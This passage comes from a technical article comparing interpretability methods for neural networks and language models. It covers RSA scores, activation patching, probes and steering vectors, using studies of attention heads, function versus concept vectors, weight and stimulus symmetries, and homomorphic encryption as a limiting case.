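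The diagonal is easy to see in a picture but barely affects an RSA score, because only 20 of the 780 pairs formed by the 40 prompts are two versions of the same problem. If a difference in binding ID and a difference in token each add 1 to the squared distance, the Pearson score is 0.95 for the ID and 0.16 for the token, although the token accounts for about two thirds of the variance. A researcher who reported only the scores might conclude that the token does not affect the head.

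Li and Webb also tested whether the label controls the answer. They averaged the activation vectors for first-position and second-position queries, then subtracted one average from a new prompt's vector and added the other. In the standard network, the answer always switched to the other attribute. The corresponding test on the ABA and ABB task showed that accuracy alone can mislead. When each token could play either role in training, the intervention switched 98% of answers. When each token always played the same role, the networks were almost perfectly accurate on similar prompts, but the intervention switched almost no answers. These networks had apparently learned which tokens play which role instead of a general rule.

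### Two ways of ranking the same heads

These studies picked heads by intervention and then used RSA to describe them. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) instead ranked every head by both methods and compared the lists. They tested four models on seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each prompt gave a few examples of a concept and asked the model to continue. The prompts were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions in English. Each concept had 50 prompts in each of these three formats, or 1,050 in all.

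For the first ranking, each head's score was the Spearman correlation between two matrices. One held the cosine similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts. The other, the hypothesis matrix, had a 1 for two prompts with the same concept, whatever their format, and a 0 otherwise. Only 14% of the pairs share a concept, so without ties among the similarities, even a head that gave every same-concept pair a higher similarity than every other pair would score no higher than 0.60.

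The second ranking used patching. Opiełka and colleagues broke the relation in the examples, e.g. by changing *hot → cold* to *house → cold*, so that the model no longer had a reason to answer *clean* with *dirty*. They then replaced one head's output with its average ā from intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

effect = P(y, with the head's output set to ā) − P(y)

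They averaged this effect over prompts, concepts and formats. The two rankings had little in common. The chance figures below follow from the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | Expected by chance | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.8 |
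| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top-five lists had no heads in common in any model, but the top-100 lists overlapped about three to seven times as much as chance would predict, so the rankings are not independent.

Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top patched heads to form a "function vector" and those of the top RSA heads to form a "concept vector". Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors grouped mainly by concept. They chose the RSA heads for this property, which partly explains the contrast, so steering is a more independent test.

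Each English prompt gave three examples of one concept, followed by two translations into French. The models usually continued by translating, but adding a vector for the first concept should make them return to it. Before the vector was added, Llama 3.1 70B gave *sweet* a probability of 2% for the query *salty*. The table shows the continuations whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

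| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | *sweet* +56 | *sweet* +49 |
| French, open-ended | *su* +31, *dou* +27 | *sweet* +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | *sweet* +35 |

*Su* and *dou* begin French words for *sweet*, so the function vector carried over the language or layout of the prompts it came from. Across concepts, function vectors generally had larger effects when the prompt formats matched, but concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Concept vectors from English prompts even made Spanish antonyms more likely in Spanish prompts, so they don't simply encode English words.

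However, tests of whether the model normally uses the RSA heads came out negative. Their vectors had almost no effect in prompts without examples, where the model has to start the task from scratch. Opiełka and colleagues also repeated the patching in Llama 3.1 70B, inserting outputs from one format into another. This should have favoured heads that work the same way in every format, but the top five heads in this test still included none of the top RSA heads. The steering experiments multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, so they show that later layers can respond to a strong concept signal, but not that those layers normally rely on it.

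Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The RSA heads may recognise the concept while the patched heads carry it out, or the RSA heads may be a backup. Patching one head at a time could overlook a backup, because its contribution matters only when other heads fail.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that symbolic induction heads carry abstract roles and are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). But Yang's prompts varied the tokens, not the layout, and a head can ignore the choice of tokens and still depend on the format. "Abstract" therefore means only that a representation stays the same under the changes a researcher has tried.

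### The same function with different matrices

If heads with the expected distances need not drive the answer, one can also ask whether the answer requires any particular distances. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, settle this for networks with two linear layers. Such a network computes hidden activations h = W₁x and an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. If the columns of X are the inputs, the table of dot products between hidden activation vectors changes from

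XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

This generalizes the stretching that Kornblith and colleagues considered, and it allows almost any arrangement of the inputs. Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed each item correctly in a hierarchy. A small non-linear network's activations for 1,024 handwritten digits could likewise be arranged as two elephants without changing its answers on the training images.

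They also work out when the function does determine the distances. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has to multiply its input by 4. The two weights could be 4 and 1, 1 and 4, or 2 and 2. The sums of their squares are 17, 17 and 8, so a penalty on large weights favours 2 and 2. In general, the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same table of dot products, which depends only on the training data. Each independent feature of the input then contributes to the squared distances in proportion to how strongly the output depends on it, so in these networks a feature's prominence would directly measure how much the network uses it.

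Resistance to random errors in the weights also produces a unique table, though it differs slightly unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Resistance to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not produce a unique table. An RSA score is therefore more informative about a network's function if its training favoured small weights. It may still reveal little about a particular feature, since Lampinen and colleagues' trained networks perfectly output a feature that accounted for only 5% of the variance.

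Small weights aren't always enough in non-linear networks, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*. In their simplest example, four units with preferred directions 90 degrees apart encode directions on a circle. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. Rotating all the preferred directions by the same angle φ doesn't change what the code can do, because a linear readout can recover the input exactly for any φ.

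The distances between inputs do change with φ. For inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the dot product of neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ, while that of opposite inputs is always 0. At φ = 0, each input activates one unit and all four inputs are equally far apart, so a correlation with the cyclic template is undefined. At φ = 45 degrees, the squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites, which matches the template exactly. A researcher who tested only these four inputs could therefore find a perfect circle in one code and no circle in another, even though both codes work equally well.

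Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. The networks ended up with different values of φ, and pairs with a larger difference in φ tended to have a lower CKA (a correlation of −0.91). The error in the reproduced images was unrelated to φ. In the simple code, normalised similarity varies much less as units are added. For the most sensitive pair of inputs, the variation is 0.5 with four units, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. Narrowly tuned units slow this decline, and training sometimes left only four distinct units in a larger layer. The argument also applies only if all directions are equivalent for the task. If a network had to recognise upright characters, some values of φ would suit the task better than others.

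Networks can also work differently even when their representational distances are very similar. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained some digit classifiers normally and pushed the units of others to specialise in particular digits. Compared with normally trained networks, the normal classifiers had an RSA score of 0.958 and the specialised ones 0.961. But the specialised networks routed digits through more separate pathways and were less accurate on blurred images (28% against 32%). RSA discards the identity of the units, so it can't show how a network divides the work among them.

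Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is an extreme case of the separation between distances and function. Lampinen and colleagues discuss it in *Representation biases* as a case where almost nothing about a system's computation can be learned from its internal states. A toy scheme encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The numbers 2 and 3 become 8 and 27. Multiplying these gives 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. This is also the encrypted form of 6, so the computer has multiplied 2 by 3 without decrypting either number.

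Distances between numbers in this code don't match distances between the original numbers. The pair 3 and 5 becomes 27 and 26, while 2 and 4 become 8 and 31. Secure schemes also add randomness, so the same number is encoded differently each time. A hypothesis matrix for the size of the numbers would then score about zero, and a linear probe would do no better than guessing, even though every step of the calculation depends on the numbers. The example proves only that a system can use a variable that neither method can find. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like this.

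### What each method adds to an intervention

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the variable either. Braun and colleagues point out that one can add a hidden unit with no outgoing connections to a network. If this unit responds only to animals, a probe can read animacy from the layer perfectly, and if its activations are large enough, the RSA score for animacy will be high too. Yet removing the unit would not change the network's outputs. A probe's failure can also mislead. When they let the weights of a network drift without changing its function, a linear decoder trained on the original activations soon stopped working, although a newly trained one could have succeeded.

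Patching can show that a component affects the answer, but not what information it carries. If moving a head's output from one prompt to another changes the answer, the head might carry the role, the token, the position or a mixture. Hypothesis matrices help distinguish these if the prompts vary role, token and position independently.

Changing activations along a probe's direction is more precise than patching, which replaces the whole activation vector. Li and Webb in effect used a difference-in-means probe when they subtracted and added averages. They estimated the difference from prompts with matched tokens, so they could change the role without changing the token.

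Probes can also show where in a network one variable replaces another. Li and Webb trained probes on ABA prompts to predict whether the first of the two final tokens was the correct answer, tested them on ABB prompts, and then did the reverse. Within one rule, a token's role determines whether it is correct, so a probe could learn either property, but the two properties give opposite predictions under the other rule. Probes on the first five of the twelve layers always tracked the token's role, and probes on the last five always tracked whether it was correct. An intervention meant to change the role should therefore target the early layers.

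RSA can suggest where to intervene, as it did for Opiełka and colleagues, but not what change to make. A single direction from a probe would not be enough for the weekday circle either, because adding a fixed vector to every day moves the whole circle without changing the Euclidean distances within it. A direct test would have to move each day's representation at the end of the prompt to a new place on the circle and check whether the answers change accordingly. David and Fomin leave that experiment to future work.
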